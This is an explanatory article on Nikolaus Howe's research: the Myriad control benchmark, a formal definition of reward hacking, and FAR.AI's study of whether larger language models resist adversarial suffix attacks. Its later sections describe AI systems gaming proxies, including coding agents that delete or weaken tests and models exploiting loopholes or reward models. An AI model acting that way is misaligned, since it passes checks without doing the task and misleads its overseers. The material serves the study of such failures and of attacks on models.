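# Nikolaus Howe: research on reward hacking and language-model robustness

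## Doctoral study at Mila and the first work on control, to early 2022

Nikolaus (Niki) Howe is a machine-learning researcher and doctoral candidate at the Université de Montréal and at Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute. People who work on AI safety know Howe mainly for a co-written 2022 paper that gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, and for a study, begun in 2023 with the non-profit FAR.AI, of whether larger language models are harder to attack. Howe's earlier research was on control, the problem of steering how a system, such as a swinging pendulum or a tumour under chemotherapy, changes over time.

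Howe holds bachelor's degrees in mathematics from Williams College and in computer science from the University of Cambridge, and a master's from the Université de Montréal, according to FAR.AI's profile page *Niki Howe*. The Org's business directory entry, *Nikolaus Howe*, also lists an undergraduate thesis on how RNA folds and internships at the physics laboratories CERN and Fermilab. Howe was at Mila by the 2020–21 academic year, when students there elected Howe as one of their representatives. Mila's *Lab Representatives* also lists Howe in that post for 2021–22.

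Howe's doctoral work has been with Pierre-Luc Bacon. According to Mila's *Pierre-Luc Bacon*, Bacon's group studies the "curse of the horizon" in reinforcement learning and optimal control, which is roughly the problem that planning gets harder the further ahead a decision's consequences reach. In 2023 Howe won a Vanier scholarship, a Canadian award for doctoral students. Vanier Canada Graduate Scholarships' *Vanier Scholars 2023* lists the proposal as *Leveraging Optimal Control of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, which is close to the subject of Howe's first control paper. The award pays $150,000 over three years, according to a University of Toronto notice about a later winner, *Jessica Bo awarded 2025 Vanier Canada Graduate Scholarship*.

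### Rewards, policies and attacks

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. An insulin pump, for example, might measure a patient's blood glucose every hour and then either give a dose or wait. In RL terms, the measurement is the state, and dosing and waiting are the possible actions. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

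Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for every hour in which glucose stays in the healthy range and 0 for any other hour. Later rewards usually count for less, here by a factor of 0.9 per hour. In half of its two-hour runs, a policy keeps glucose in range for both hours and earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. In the other half, it keeps glucose in range for only the first hour and earns 1. Its expected return, the average total discounted reward, is 1.45. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

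The designer wants a healthy patient, which is the true reward. But the sensor only measures glucose on the hour, so the designer rewards a healthy measurement instead. This is a proxy reward, an imperfect measure that training optimises in place of the true reward. A policy could bring glucose into range for each measurement and let it fall dangerously low in between. This would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, which is reward hacking.

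An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input meant to make a model err. One example is shifting the sensor's signal by a few units so that the pump doses a patient who needs nothing. Another is appending a string of odd characters to a spam message so that a language model classes it as harmless. Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly under such attacks. Finding a change that works can take thousands of attempts, and each attempt uses compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train, attack or defend a model.

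### Myriad: control problems for machine learning

In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, Howe described the early work as developing "deep learning-based alternatives to RL" (*Nikolaus Howe*). That work is a software package, presented in *Myriad* (2022), which Howe wrote with Dufort-Labbé, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Bacon. The package gives machine-learning researchers 17 control problems from medicine, ecology, epidemiology and engineering, along with the classical methods for solving them. The paper appeared in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference.

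The popular RL testbeds of the time, such as OpenAI Gym and the Atari games of the Arcade Learning Environment, run in discrete time steps and are mostly game-like. Myriad's problems run in continuous time, so a user can sample them at any rate or at irregular intervals. In the cancer problem, the control is the strength of a drug, and the cost is the sum of tumour density and side effects. In another, wildlife managers set hunting rates in a forest and in the national park inside it, and the cost increases with hunting and with each bear that leaves the forest. Twelve of the 17 problems follow examples in Lenhart and Workman's 2007 textbook on optimal control in biology. The other five are engineering problems, including the pendulum and the cart-pole, which are long-standing exercises more than applications.

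Howe and colleagues wrote the package in JAX, a Python library that automatically computes the derivatives of a program and can run on graphics processors. Neural-network training and classical planning both rely on derivatives, which measure how a small change in a number would change the result.

### Trajectory optimisation and direct single shooting

The classical methods in Myriad belong to trajectory optimisation. The planner knows the dynamics, meaning a function f that gives the rate at which the state x changes under a control u, and also knows the cost c at each moment. The task is to choose the control over the whole period so as to

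minimise ∫ c(x(t), u(t), t) dt, subject to dx/dt = f(x(t), u(t)) and a given starting state.

Some problems also require a particular final state or limit the state and control. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so trajectory optimisation has a similar aim to RL, but it produces one schedule of actions from one starting point, whereas RL produces a policy covering every state.

Direct single shooting is perhaps the simplest such method:

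1. Replace the continuous control with a finite list of numbers, one for each of a series of moments, and interpolate between them. The benchmark runs used 100.
2. Add one extra coordinate to the state. It starts at zero and grows at the rate c, so it keeps a running total of the cost.
3. Integrate the dynamics forward from the starting state. At the end, the extra coordinate holds the total cost and the others hold the final state.
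4. Work out how the total cost and the final state depend on each number in the list. Adjust the numbers to lower the cost and to bring the final state towards its target, if it has one.
5. Go back to step 3 until the adjustments stop helping.

Howe and colleagues illustrate this with a projectile that must be at a height of 100 metres exactly 100 seconds after launch, without air resistance. Its height after t seconds is vt − ½gt², where g is gravitational acceleration and the launch speed v is the only unknown. With g = 9.81 m/s², the height after 100 seconds is 100v − 49,050 metres, which equals 100 metres when v = 491.5 m/s.

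Shooting finds the same answer by correcting a guess. A first guess of 400 m/s gives a final height of −9,050 metres, which is 9,150 too low. Each extra metre per second of launch speed adds 100 metres to the final height, so the guess has to rise by 91.5 to 491.5 m/s. One correction is enough because final height is a linear function of launch speed. With air resistance, the function would no longer be linear and the solver would need several corrections. The paper's plot shows four rounds, with heights between about −400 and 200 metres. The plotted example must use much weaker gravity than Earth's, since a projectile launched at 491.5 m/s climbs past 12 kilometres before it falls back.

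Single shooting cannot constrain the states along the way, so a planner for a robot arm could not rule out a collision halfway through the movement. It also has to integrate from start to finish in order, which is slow over long periods and weakens the derivatives that reach the earliest controls. Myriad therefore also includes multiple shooting, which cuts the period into intervals, solves them in parallel and requires the end of each to meet the start of the next. On the projectile problem, multiple shooting needed five rounds and single shooting needed four, but each round of multiple shooting was faster.

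### Planning with dynamics that nobody has written down

In practice, a system's dynamics are often unknown. If an expert can supply the form of the equations, only their coefficients are missing, and Howe and colleagues recovered those well from simulated data. A pendulum's motion depends only on gravity divided by length and on mass times length squared. The learned values gave 10.0 and 1.0 for these quantities, matching the true values, even though the individual parameters were off, with gravity at 11.943 instead of 10, mass at 0.701 instead of 1, and length at 1.194 instead of 1. Data on the motion alone cannot determine the individual parameters, because different pendulums can move identically.

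If no expert can supply the equations, Myriad uses a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), a neural network that takes the current state and control and returns the state's rate of change. Integrating this output gives a predicted trajectory, and training reduces the mean squared difference between that trajectory and noisy observations of the real one. A planner can then use the trained network in place of the true dynamics.

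The paper's new algorithm merges the two stages by training the network on the error of the plan itself. It is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns from examples of behaviour. The algorithm starts with a random network and a random plan. It takes a few planning steps (five by default) using the network's current, probably wrong, model of the world, and tracks how the plan depends on the network's parameters. It then measures the trajectory error and uses the chain rule to calculate how the parameters affect it, multiplying the effect of the plan on the error by the effect of the parameters on the plan. After updating the network, it resumes planning from where it left off.

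The difficulty lies in differentiating through the planner. Standard solvers such as ipopt and SLSQP do not allow it, so Howe and colleagues wrote a simpler one. It forms the Lagrangian

L(y, λ) = f(y) + λh(y),

where y stands for the planned states and controls, f(y) now for the cost of the plan, h(y) for the amount by which the plan breaks a constraint, and λ for a price on breaking it. The solver changes y to lower L and changes λ to raise it, so a constraint that stays broken grows steadily more expensive.

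These two updates can cycle or diverge. For example, with the single constraint y = 0 and no cost, L = λy. From y = 1 and λ = 0, a plain update with a step size of 0.5 leads to (1, 0.5), which is 1.12 from the solution at (0, 0), farther than the starting distance of 1. The extragradient method, which the paper proposes as a remedy, calculates the same step, takes the derivatives at the new point, and applies them from the original position. This gives (0.75, 0.5), at a distance of 0.90.

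Howe and colleagues also tried the implicit function theorem, which gives the planner's derivative without working back through its steps. This works only when the plan is almost exactly optimal, and reaching that accuracy in every round took too much computation, so they used a handful of partial steps instead.

### Results and limits

Howe and colleagues report scores for the merged method on 14 problems. The table compares a selection of these with the scores for planning on the true dynamics and for planning on a neural ODE trained beforehand. Lower cost is better, and a negative cost is a gain. For problems that require a particular final state, the brackets show how far the plan missed it, in position for the mountain car and in angle for the pendulum.

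| Problem | True dynamics | Model learned first, then plan | Model and plan learned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | 20.57 | 20.57 | 20.58 |
| Glucose | 1354.02 | 1354.02 | 1354.12 |
| Bacteria | −7.98 | −2.72 | −7.60 |
| Timber harvest | −5104.67 | −3928.77 | −500.00 |
| Tumour | 7571.67 | 8468.68 | 9161.23 |
| Mountain car | 8.57 (0) | 15.87 (0.03) | 3000 (0.39) |
| Predator and prey | 1.79 (0) | 1.95 (0.14) | 1.04 (1.84) |
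| Pendulum | 25.75 (0) | 20.88 (0.37) | 1.90 (2.69) |

On six of the 14 problems, the merged method came within one per cent of the score for the true dynamics, a good result for a program that started without the equations. All six are biological problems with no required final state. On the five problems that do require one, the merged method missed it every time. It scored well on the pendulum because its plan saved effort by leaving the pendulum 2.69 radians, or about 154 degrees, from upright. Learning the model first usually worked better on the harder problems, with the bacteria problem the clear exception.

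The figures are also somewhat flattering. The authors reported the best performance they could reach in each setting, without error bars, and chose whichever network size scored better on each problem. Planning with the true dynamics is an imperfect standard for comparison, since single shooting failed to land the rocket in Myriad's rocket problem even with the correct equations. On a laptop, the merged method took about ten hours per problem, compared with two hours to train a neural ODE separately and about a minute to plan when the dynamics were known.

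Howe and colleagues acknowledge choosing many of Myriad's problems partly because classical methods could already solve them. Every problem has fewer than ten state variables, so Myriad cannot test systems that learn from images, and they warn against using its simplified models for real medical or ecological decisions. An important limitation of the merged method, they write, is that it cannot learn a cost function. A person has to write one, and the method treats it as a correct statement of what the designer wants.

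## A formal definition of reward hacking, 2022

Howe's other NeurIPS paper of 2022 is about what can go wrong when a reward function differs slightly from what its designer wants. Howe wrote it with Joar Skalse of the University of Oxford, and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger, both then at the University of Cambridge. The paper lists Skalse and Krueger as equal contributors but does not specify what each author contributed. The conference proceedings list it as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, where "gaming" means the same as "hacking".

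Researchers already had many examples of reward hacking. In a racing game, a boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set out to state exactly when a proxy allows this kind of failure.

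### The definition

Write J1(p) for the expected return of a policy p under a reward function R1, and J2(p) for its expected return under R2. In a given environment and for a given set of policies, R1 and R2 are a hackable pair if the set contains policies p and q such that

J1(p) < J1(q) and J2(p) > J2(q).

With R1 as the true reward and R2 as the proxy, the pair is unhackable if no switch from a policy q to a policy p raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. A switch that raises the proxy reward but leaves the true reward unchanged does not make the pair hackable.

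Skalse and colleagues leave training out of the definition. Deep RL is unpredictable and often stops short of the best policy, so they make no assumption about which policies a system will pass through. Any two policies in the set can therefore make a pair of reward functions hackable.

The easy unhackable pairs to find are those where the two reward functions are equivalent or one of them is trivial, but these aren't much use. Equivalent reward functions rank all policies in the same order, as a reward function and its double do. A trivial reward function gives every policy the same expected return. The paper's main question is whether any other unhackable pairs exist. If they do, a designer could write a simpler reward function than the true one and still optimise it safely.

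### The cleaning robot

Suppose a household robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it eight policies. Each room has a reward, and a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The owner cares equally about all three rooms, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but asks only for the attic and the bedroom, so the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. This pair is unhackable because raising the proxy return never lowers the true return. A policy with a higher proxy return must clean at least one more of the two requested rooms, which offsets the loss if it skips the kitchen.

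If the owner asks only for the attic, the proxy is [1, 0, 0]. The pair is hackable because switching from cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1.

An owner might also ask for all three rooms without mentioning that some matter more than others. The proxy is then [1, 1, 1], and whether it is safe depends on how uneven the true rewards are:

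| Rooms cleaned | Proxy [1, 1, 1] | True reward [1, 1.5, 2] | True reward [1, 1.5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The proxy is unhackable if the kitchen is worth 2, but if it is worth 3, the robot would score higher on the proxy by cleaning the other two rooms instead, which would leave the owner worse off.

Skalse and colleagues offer the intuition that leaving things out is fine as long as together they matter less than any one thing left in, but this can fail. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 0.7 for the kitchen, and the owner forgets the kitchen. The bedroom alone then beats the attic and kitchen by 1.5 to 1 under the proxy but loses by 1.5 to 1.7 under the true reward. In the paper's appendix, they concede that no simple rule seems to work and that a designer has to compare every pair of sets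 of rooms.

### Why safe proxies are so rare

The argument is shortest for policies with a memory, which can choose randomly between two plans at the start and then follow the chosen one. Suppose R1 and R2 are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Under each reward, any other policy p is worth the same as some random choice between these two. If the chance of choosing the best policy were 60% under R1 and 80% under R2, a policy with a 70% chance would beat p under R1 and lose to it under R2, which would make the pair hackable. The percentages must therefore match for every policy, so R1 and R2 are equivalent.

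Ordinary policies have no memory. In a corridor, such a policy can choose left or right at random at every step, but it cannot pick a direction once and keep to it. For these policies the proof relies on visit counts. A visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. Expected return is each reward multiplied by its visit count, added up:

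J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a).

The insulin pump policy from the previous section keeps glucose in range for the first hour of every run and for the second hour of half of them. Its discounted count of in-range hours is 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, and its count of out-of-range hours is 0.45. With a reward of 1 for each in-range hour and 0 for each out-of-range hour, the return is 1.45, as before. If the designer changed the reward for an out-of-range hour to −2, the counts would stay the same and the return would fall to 1.45 − 0.90 = 0.55. Expected return is therefore a linear function of the visit counts, with the rewards as weights.

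Because returns are linear in visit counts, very few proxies are safe. Suppose two visit counts, x and y, can vary independently, with J1 = 2x + y and J2 = x + 2y. Both returns increase with x and with y. But raising x by 0.1 and lowering y by 0.1 increases J1 by 0.1 and reduces J2 by 0.1, so the pair is hackable. Such a change exists whenever two non-trivial reward functions weight the counts in different proportions.

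Theorem 1 turns this into a general result. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any unhackable pair of non-trivial reward functions is equivalent. Here, "open" means that every small enough change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Every policy in an open set takes every action with some probability, so it reaches every state. One can therefore recover its action probabilities from its visit counts, and small free changes in the probabilities correspond to small free changes in the counts.
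2. If R1 and R2 weighted the counts in different proportions, some small change within the open set would raise J1 and lower J2. An unhackable pair must therefore use the same proportions.
3. Because return is linear, the two functions then agree about every policy, including those far from the open set.

The set of all policies contains an open set. So does the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best one, and so does the set of policies that nearly always take one particular action in each state. Ignoring bad or very random policies therefore does not help.

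The abstract overstates this by saying that, when policies may randomise freely, two reward functions can be unhackable only if at least one is constant. Equivalent reward functions are also unhackable. For example, a reward function ranks policies the same way as its double, and neither needs to be constant.

### Finite sets of policies

Suppose the policies A, B and C have true returns of 2, 1 and 0, and proxy returns of 2, 1 and 1. The proxy ranks B and C equally but never reverses the true order of two policies, so the pair of rewards is unhackable but not equivalent. The pair becomes hackable if we add a randomised policy that follows A a quarter of the time and C otherwise, because its true return (0.5) is lower than B's but its proxy return (1.25) is higher.

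Theorem 2 applies to finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. For any such set, every reward function R1 has at least one non-trivial R2 that is unhackable with respect to R1 but not equivalent to it. Gradually changing R1 into −R1, while avoiding trivial functions, produces one. This change reverses every strict ranking, and each ranking must pass through a tie before it reverses. The reward function at the first tie is a suitable R2, because it ties at least two policies that R1 ranked strictly but reverses none of R1's rankings.

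The published theorem requires only that two of the policies have different visit counts. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) show that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. The simplest counterexample is a set of two policies. A non-trivial proxy ranks them either in the same order as the true reward, which makes it equivalent, or in the opposite order, which makes it hackable. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the gap a minor oversight and prove the corrected version.

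The theorem probably has little practical value. In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary for the Alignment Forum, Skalse explains that it holds essentially because one can change a reward function slightly without reversing any of its rankings. To find a proxy that way, a designer would already need to know the true reward almost exactly.

### Simplification

The proxy for A, B and C is what Skalse and colleagues call a simplification. It turns at least one strict ranking into a tie, keeps all existing ties and reverses no rankings. Simplification is narrower than unhackability, which also lets a proxy break ties.

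Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a reward function has a non-trivial simplification on a finite set of policies. A simplification must keep policies tied if they are tied under the true reward, so it must give no weight to the differences between their visit counts. A non-trivial simplification exists if the visit counts across the whole set also differ in at least two other independent ways. If they differ in only one other way, any reward function that keeps the ties ranks the policies in the same order as the true reward, ranks them in reverse, or ties them all.

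As an example, Skalse and colleagues used a computer to analyze an environment with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. The action determines the next state, each run is equally likely to start in either state, and the discount factor is 0.5. The policy that takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1 is called π01, and the other three deterministic policies are named the same way. There are 24 ways to strictly order the four policies, but reward functions can produce only 12 of them.

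The missing orderings are impossible because the visit counts link the four returns. Adding up the discounted rewards for each policy gives

3J(π01) + J(π10) = 2J(π00) + 2J(π11)

for every reward function. No reward function can therefore rank π01 and π10 both above π00 and π11, for example.

The same equation limits which simplifications are possible. Consider the ordering π00 < π01 < π11 < π10. Skalse and colleagues give a reward function that makes the returns of the two worst policies equal: 0 for staying in state 0, 3 for moving from state 0 to state 1, 2 for moving back, and 1 for staying in state 1. The returns, in the same order, are then 1, 1, 3 and 5. But no non-trivial simplification can make the returns of the middle two policies equal. If π01 and π11 had the same return, the equation would make the return of π00 the average of that shared return and the return of π10. Since the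 return of π00 must not be higher than that of π01 or π11, all four returns would have to be equal.

### Can anyone safely reward a narrow task?

Designers often hope to reward one task, such as washing dishes, without writing down everything else that people care about. Skalse and colleagues treat the task reward as a proxy for a broader reward that covers human values, and conclude that the two "will invariably be hackable". They argue that reward functions learned from human judgements are almost certainly hackable too, "and so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and checking the policy before it is deployed. They also suggest alternatives to optimising a reward, including imitation learning and RL with explicit constraints.

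Theorem 1 supports the claim about hackability, unless the narrow reward is equivalent to the broad one. It guarantees only that some harmful switch between policies exists. The harm could be very small, and training might never make that switch, so the theorem does not show that optimising the proxy is unsafe.

The authors largely accept this. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also note that, with some care, people had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

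Skalse and colleagues' biggest concern is that the definition is symmetric. A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return can make a pair of reward functions hackable just as easily as one with a high proxy return and a low true return. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would score badly on the task and very well on human values. That possibility is enough to make the pair hackable, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover it. They worry more about simple behaviours with low proxy and high true returns, which a system might learn early in training. The designer would come to trust the proxy while the true reward was still high, and further training would then lower the true reward.

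Unless a proxy ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, comparing the two reward functions will not show that the proxy is safe to optimise without limit. Any assurance has to come from restricting the policies or controlling the optimisation, which is also the paper's conclusion. For future work, the paper suggests ignoring disagreements smaller than some threshold ε, or weighting each disagreement by how likely training is to encounter it.

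### Definitions based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject the 2022 definition as too restrictive. They read it as requiring a safe proxy to be a multiple of the true reward. This slightly overstates Theorem 1, since adding the same amount to every reward also preserves the order of the policies, but they are right that real proxies will almost never qualify as safe. They also want a definition to exclude reward functions that nobody would choose as a proxy. For example, the negative of the true reward forms a hackable pair with the true reward, but a designer who optimised the negative would have picked the wrong target.

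Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimised it, self-driving cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but completely stopped the cars on the ramps.

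This definition comes with a guarantee:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

The gains in proxy and true reward are both relative to the base policy and in standard deviations, r is the correlation between the two rewards, and χ² measures how far the new policy's visit counts have moved from the base policy's. If r = 0.8, the proxy gain is 2 and χ² = 4, the true reward rises by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 16 instead, the lower bound is −0.5, so the true reward might fall. The remedy is to penalise χ² during training.

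In a simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The base policy had a true reward of −72,600. Optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered the true reward to −599,000. With the penalty, the true reward rose to −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. These results use the penalty strength that worked best, which a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have trouble finding.

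The approach also needs a reasonable base policy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) address cases where no high-performing base policy is available. Their method keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction to it from preferences between pairs of runs. They describe the 2022 definition as canonical but strict, and apply both that definition and the correlation-based one to their repaired rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds only on the correlation-based definition.

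### World models and language models

The mathematics of the 2022 paper has also been applied to models of an environment's dynamics. A planner that learns these dynamics, as some of Myriad's do, can exploit errors in its learned model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this exploitation by replacing the two reward functions in the 2022 definition with two models of the dynamics. The original proof does not carry over because return is not linear in the dynamics. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a more general proof that covers both cases and yields Theorem 1 as a corollary. The safe pairs of Theorem 2 have no counterpart for dynamics models, since on some finite sets of policies every two models are equivalent.

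They also take up the idea of a threshold. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learned transition probabilities are off by at most δ, then the two models never disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions, provided that the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

½ × (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)),

where γ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the limit is 11 steps. A discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 and is safe by this standard, while 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 and is not covered.

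Researchers who study language models tend to use "reward hacking" more loosely than the 2022 paper does. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) cite the paper for an informal definition in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes, and find that reward hacking is still common in modern systems. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the term now covers exploiting a learned reward, passing the visible tests without solving the problem, tampering with the environment where code runs, and neglecting unmeasured aspects of quality. The survey cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of it trained with RL, did so in 13.9%.

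Calculating rates like these requires classifying individual runs. The 2022 definition cannot do this, because hackability is a property of two reward functions, not of a model's behavior in a particular run. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a study of coding agents, instead defines reward hacking by a list of forbidden acts, such as deleting or weakening a test. An agent that does either counts as reward hacking even if its final answer is correct.

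## The robustness project at FAR.AI and its first results, 2023 to 2024

Howe explained the motive for this research in a two-paragraph statement for the Future of Life Institute, undated but probably from 2023. Howe saw "a meaningful chance" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, would arrive within 50 years, though the statement gives no evidence for that figure. Howe wrote that AGI would certainly transform society, but that nobody can guarantee the change would be for the better, and that it could even end all life on Earth. Howe focused on RL, believing that many of the greatest dangers come from systems that learn this way and then act as agents in pursuit of goals. At the time, Howe planned to study adversarial attacks on superhuman RL systems.

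The project Howe went on to lead at FAR.AI studied language models instead. FAR.AI pursues AI safety research too large for individual academics and too early for most companies. It started in July 2022 and had 12 full-time staff by the end of 2023, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). Its co-founder and chief executive, Adam Gleave, holds a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, and previously worked at Google DeepMind, according to the profile page *Adam Gleave*.

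The contribution statement in the project's 2025 paper credits Howe with starting the project in June 2023, building the fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular purpose) and adversarial training, creating two of the tasks and leading the writing. In July 2024, Howe, Zajac and colleagues (2024), including Gleave and Howe's doctoral supervisor, Pierre-Luc Bacon, published the first results in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*. They also presented the work as a poster at an AI safety workshop at ICML 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

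### The case for studying robustness

A post on FAR.AI's website, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, accompanied the paper and gave the reasons for the project. The first reason is misuse. Companies and governments already use AI where someone has a motive to fool it, as in algorithmic trading or network intrusion detection. Assistants with access to a user's email and files add new risks, because an attacker could trick them into leaking private data or taking harmful actions. The FAR.AI team considers robustness necessary but not sufficient for safe use in such settings.

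The second reason connects the project to Howe's earlier work on reward hacking. Developers often train a "student" model to score well with a "teacher" model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, the teacher is a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer, and the student is a language model trained to get higher scores from it. These scores are a proxy reward. An answer that scores well without being good works like an adversarial attack on the reward model, but no human attacker has to write it, because training itself searches for high scores.

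According to the post, a student will exploit its teacher "in most circumstances". This goes further than the 2022 theorems on reward hacking, which don't cover what training will find. FAR.AI's research agenda from March 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, also gives practical evidence: reward models for language still give high scores to some gibberish. Developers therefore penalise the student for moving too far from the model it started as, the same kind of remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed.

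Howe gave feedback on drafts of that agenda, which covers attacks on superhuman game-playing systems and the scaling of robustness. It rates training on a learned reward as highly exposed to exploitation. It rates the exposure of imitation learning as low to medium, since deceiving people would do little to help a system match demonstrations, but the performance of such a system also stops at about the human level.

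FAR.AI drew on its own research into Go to argue that models would not necessarily stop being easy to fool as they became more capable. A team there trained an adversary to play against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games. The researchers had picked Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since they are trained specifically to beat an opponent.

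They accepted that Go might be a special case, and that greater capability often does help. The agenda's subjective guess is a 20% chance that someone solves robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that someone solves it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever does. By "solved" the agenda means only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

### Why measure robustness by scale?

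In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues showed that developers could accurately predict a language model's performance from its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the amount of training data and the compute. Developers could then estimate how good a larger model would be before paying to train it. A similar trend for robustness would let safety researchers concentrate on the weaknesses that need new methods rather than those that will go away with larger models.

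It was unclear whether larger language models would be more robust. Larger models had done worse at some tasks, such as answering questions about common misconceptions. In image recognition, larger models were more robust, although some researchers judged the improvement too slow to solve the problem. Howe and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on language models as mixed. Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were harder to attack, while Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that some attacks worked better on them.

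As models grow, they become more capable and people trust them with more, so knowing whether robustness improves with scale is not enough. The 2023 agenda therefore compares how fast robustness and capability improve with scale. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between them widens. If both improve at about the same rate, the gap stays constant, and if robustness improves faster, the gap eventually closes.

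At the project's start, Gleave, Howe and others hoped to go further and eventually predict, for a given task and training method, how much compute an attacker would need to find an input that the model gets wrong. In *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023), FAR.AI compared the field with civil engineering, where engineers calculate the load on each part of a bridge before choosing materials. AI developers have no equivalent calculation, so they have to build a model and then test it.

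### The first study

In late 2023 the team was working with simple artificial languages. The published study uses four tasks, each with two possible answers. The table gives each task's question and the accuracy of the smallest and largest models before any attack. The team created the last two tasks in the table for the project.

| Task | Question | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
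| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.5% | 99% |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive or negative? | 87.5% | 98% |
| PasswordMatch | Does the password entered match the one in the instructions? | 100% | 100% |
| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | 83.6% | 97.6% |

Tasks like these have a clear correct answer, whereas people can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. This makes robustness easy to measure, but the tasks are somewhat different from what the chatbots that worry people most do.

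All the models came from Pythia, a family of ten language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained them on the same data with the same procedure, so size is the main difference between them. Howe and colleagues replaced the part of each model that predicts the next word with a part that chooses between two labels, which left the models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

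The study uses two attacks, RandomToken and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Both add ten tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of the text without changing the rest, except in PasswordMatch, where they may replace the password the user enters. RandomToken is a simple baseline, and GCG was among the most effective attacks known at the time. The added tokens should not change the right answer, since a spam email with ten odd tokens at the end is still spam, and the team checked this by hand on a random sample. The study does not cover other methods real attackers can use, such as rewording a request or persuading a model to do something.

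Howe and colleagues measure robustness by the attack success rate, the share of inputs a model handled correctly before an attack that it gets wrong afterward. If a model classifies 190 of 200 emails correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 57 of those 190, the attack success rate is 57/190, or 30%.

### Larger models without a defence

The first experiments used models trained only on clean (unattacked) examples. Larger models tended to be more robust, but the effect was weak and irregular. On IMDB, the typical attack success rate rose at two of the steps up in model size. On Spam, models with over 100 million parameters were clearly more robust than smaller ones, but robustness then improved little until about 1 billion parameters.

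In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about the project, Gleave (2024) called this picture "a mess". He said that the attack success rate on Spam fell from around 90% to 10% between the smallest and largest models. That is a substantial drop, so the paper's summary, "little to no benefit from model scale", fits some tasks better than others. But the drop required a roughly thousandfold increase in model size, which is a very inefficient way to gain robustness.

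To find the source of the irregularity, the team wanted to compare several models of the same size, each trained from scratch. Pythia has only one training run per size, so they instead took several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from near the end of the original run and fine-tuned each on the same task. Robustness varied among these near-identical models at least as much as it did across a tenfold difference in size. Changing the random starting values for fine-tuning also affected robustness, but less.

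The post's explanation, which is a conjecture, is that training can reach many solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, only some of which hold up under attack, and that chance largely decides which one a model reaches. The small models varied less than the large ones, perhaps only because the attack succeeded against nearly all of them. Because of this variation, comparing one small model with one large model gives very weak evidence about the effect of size.

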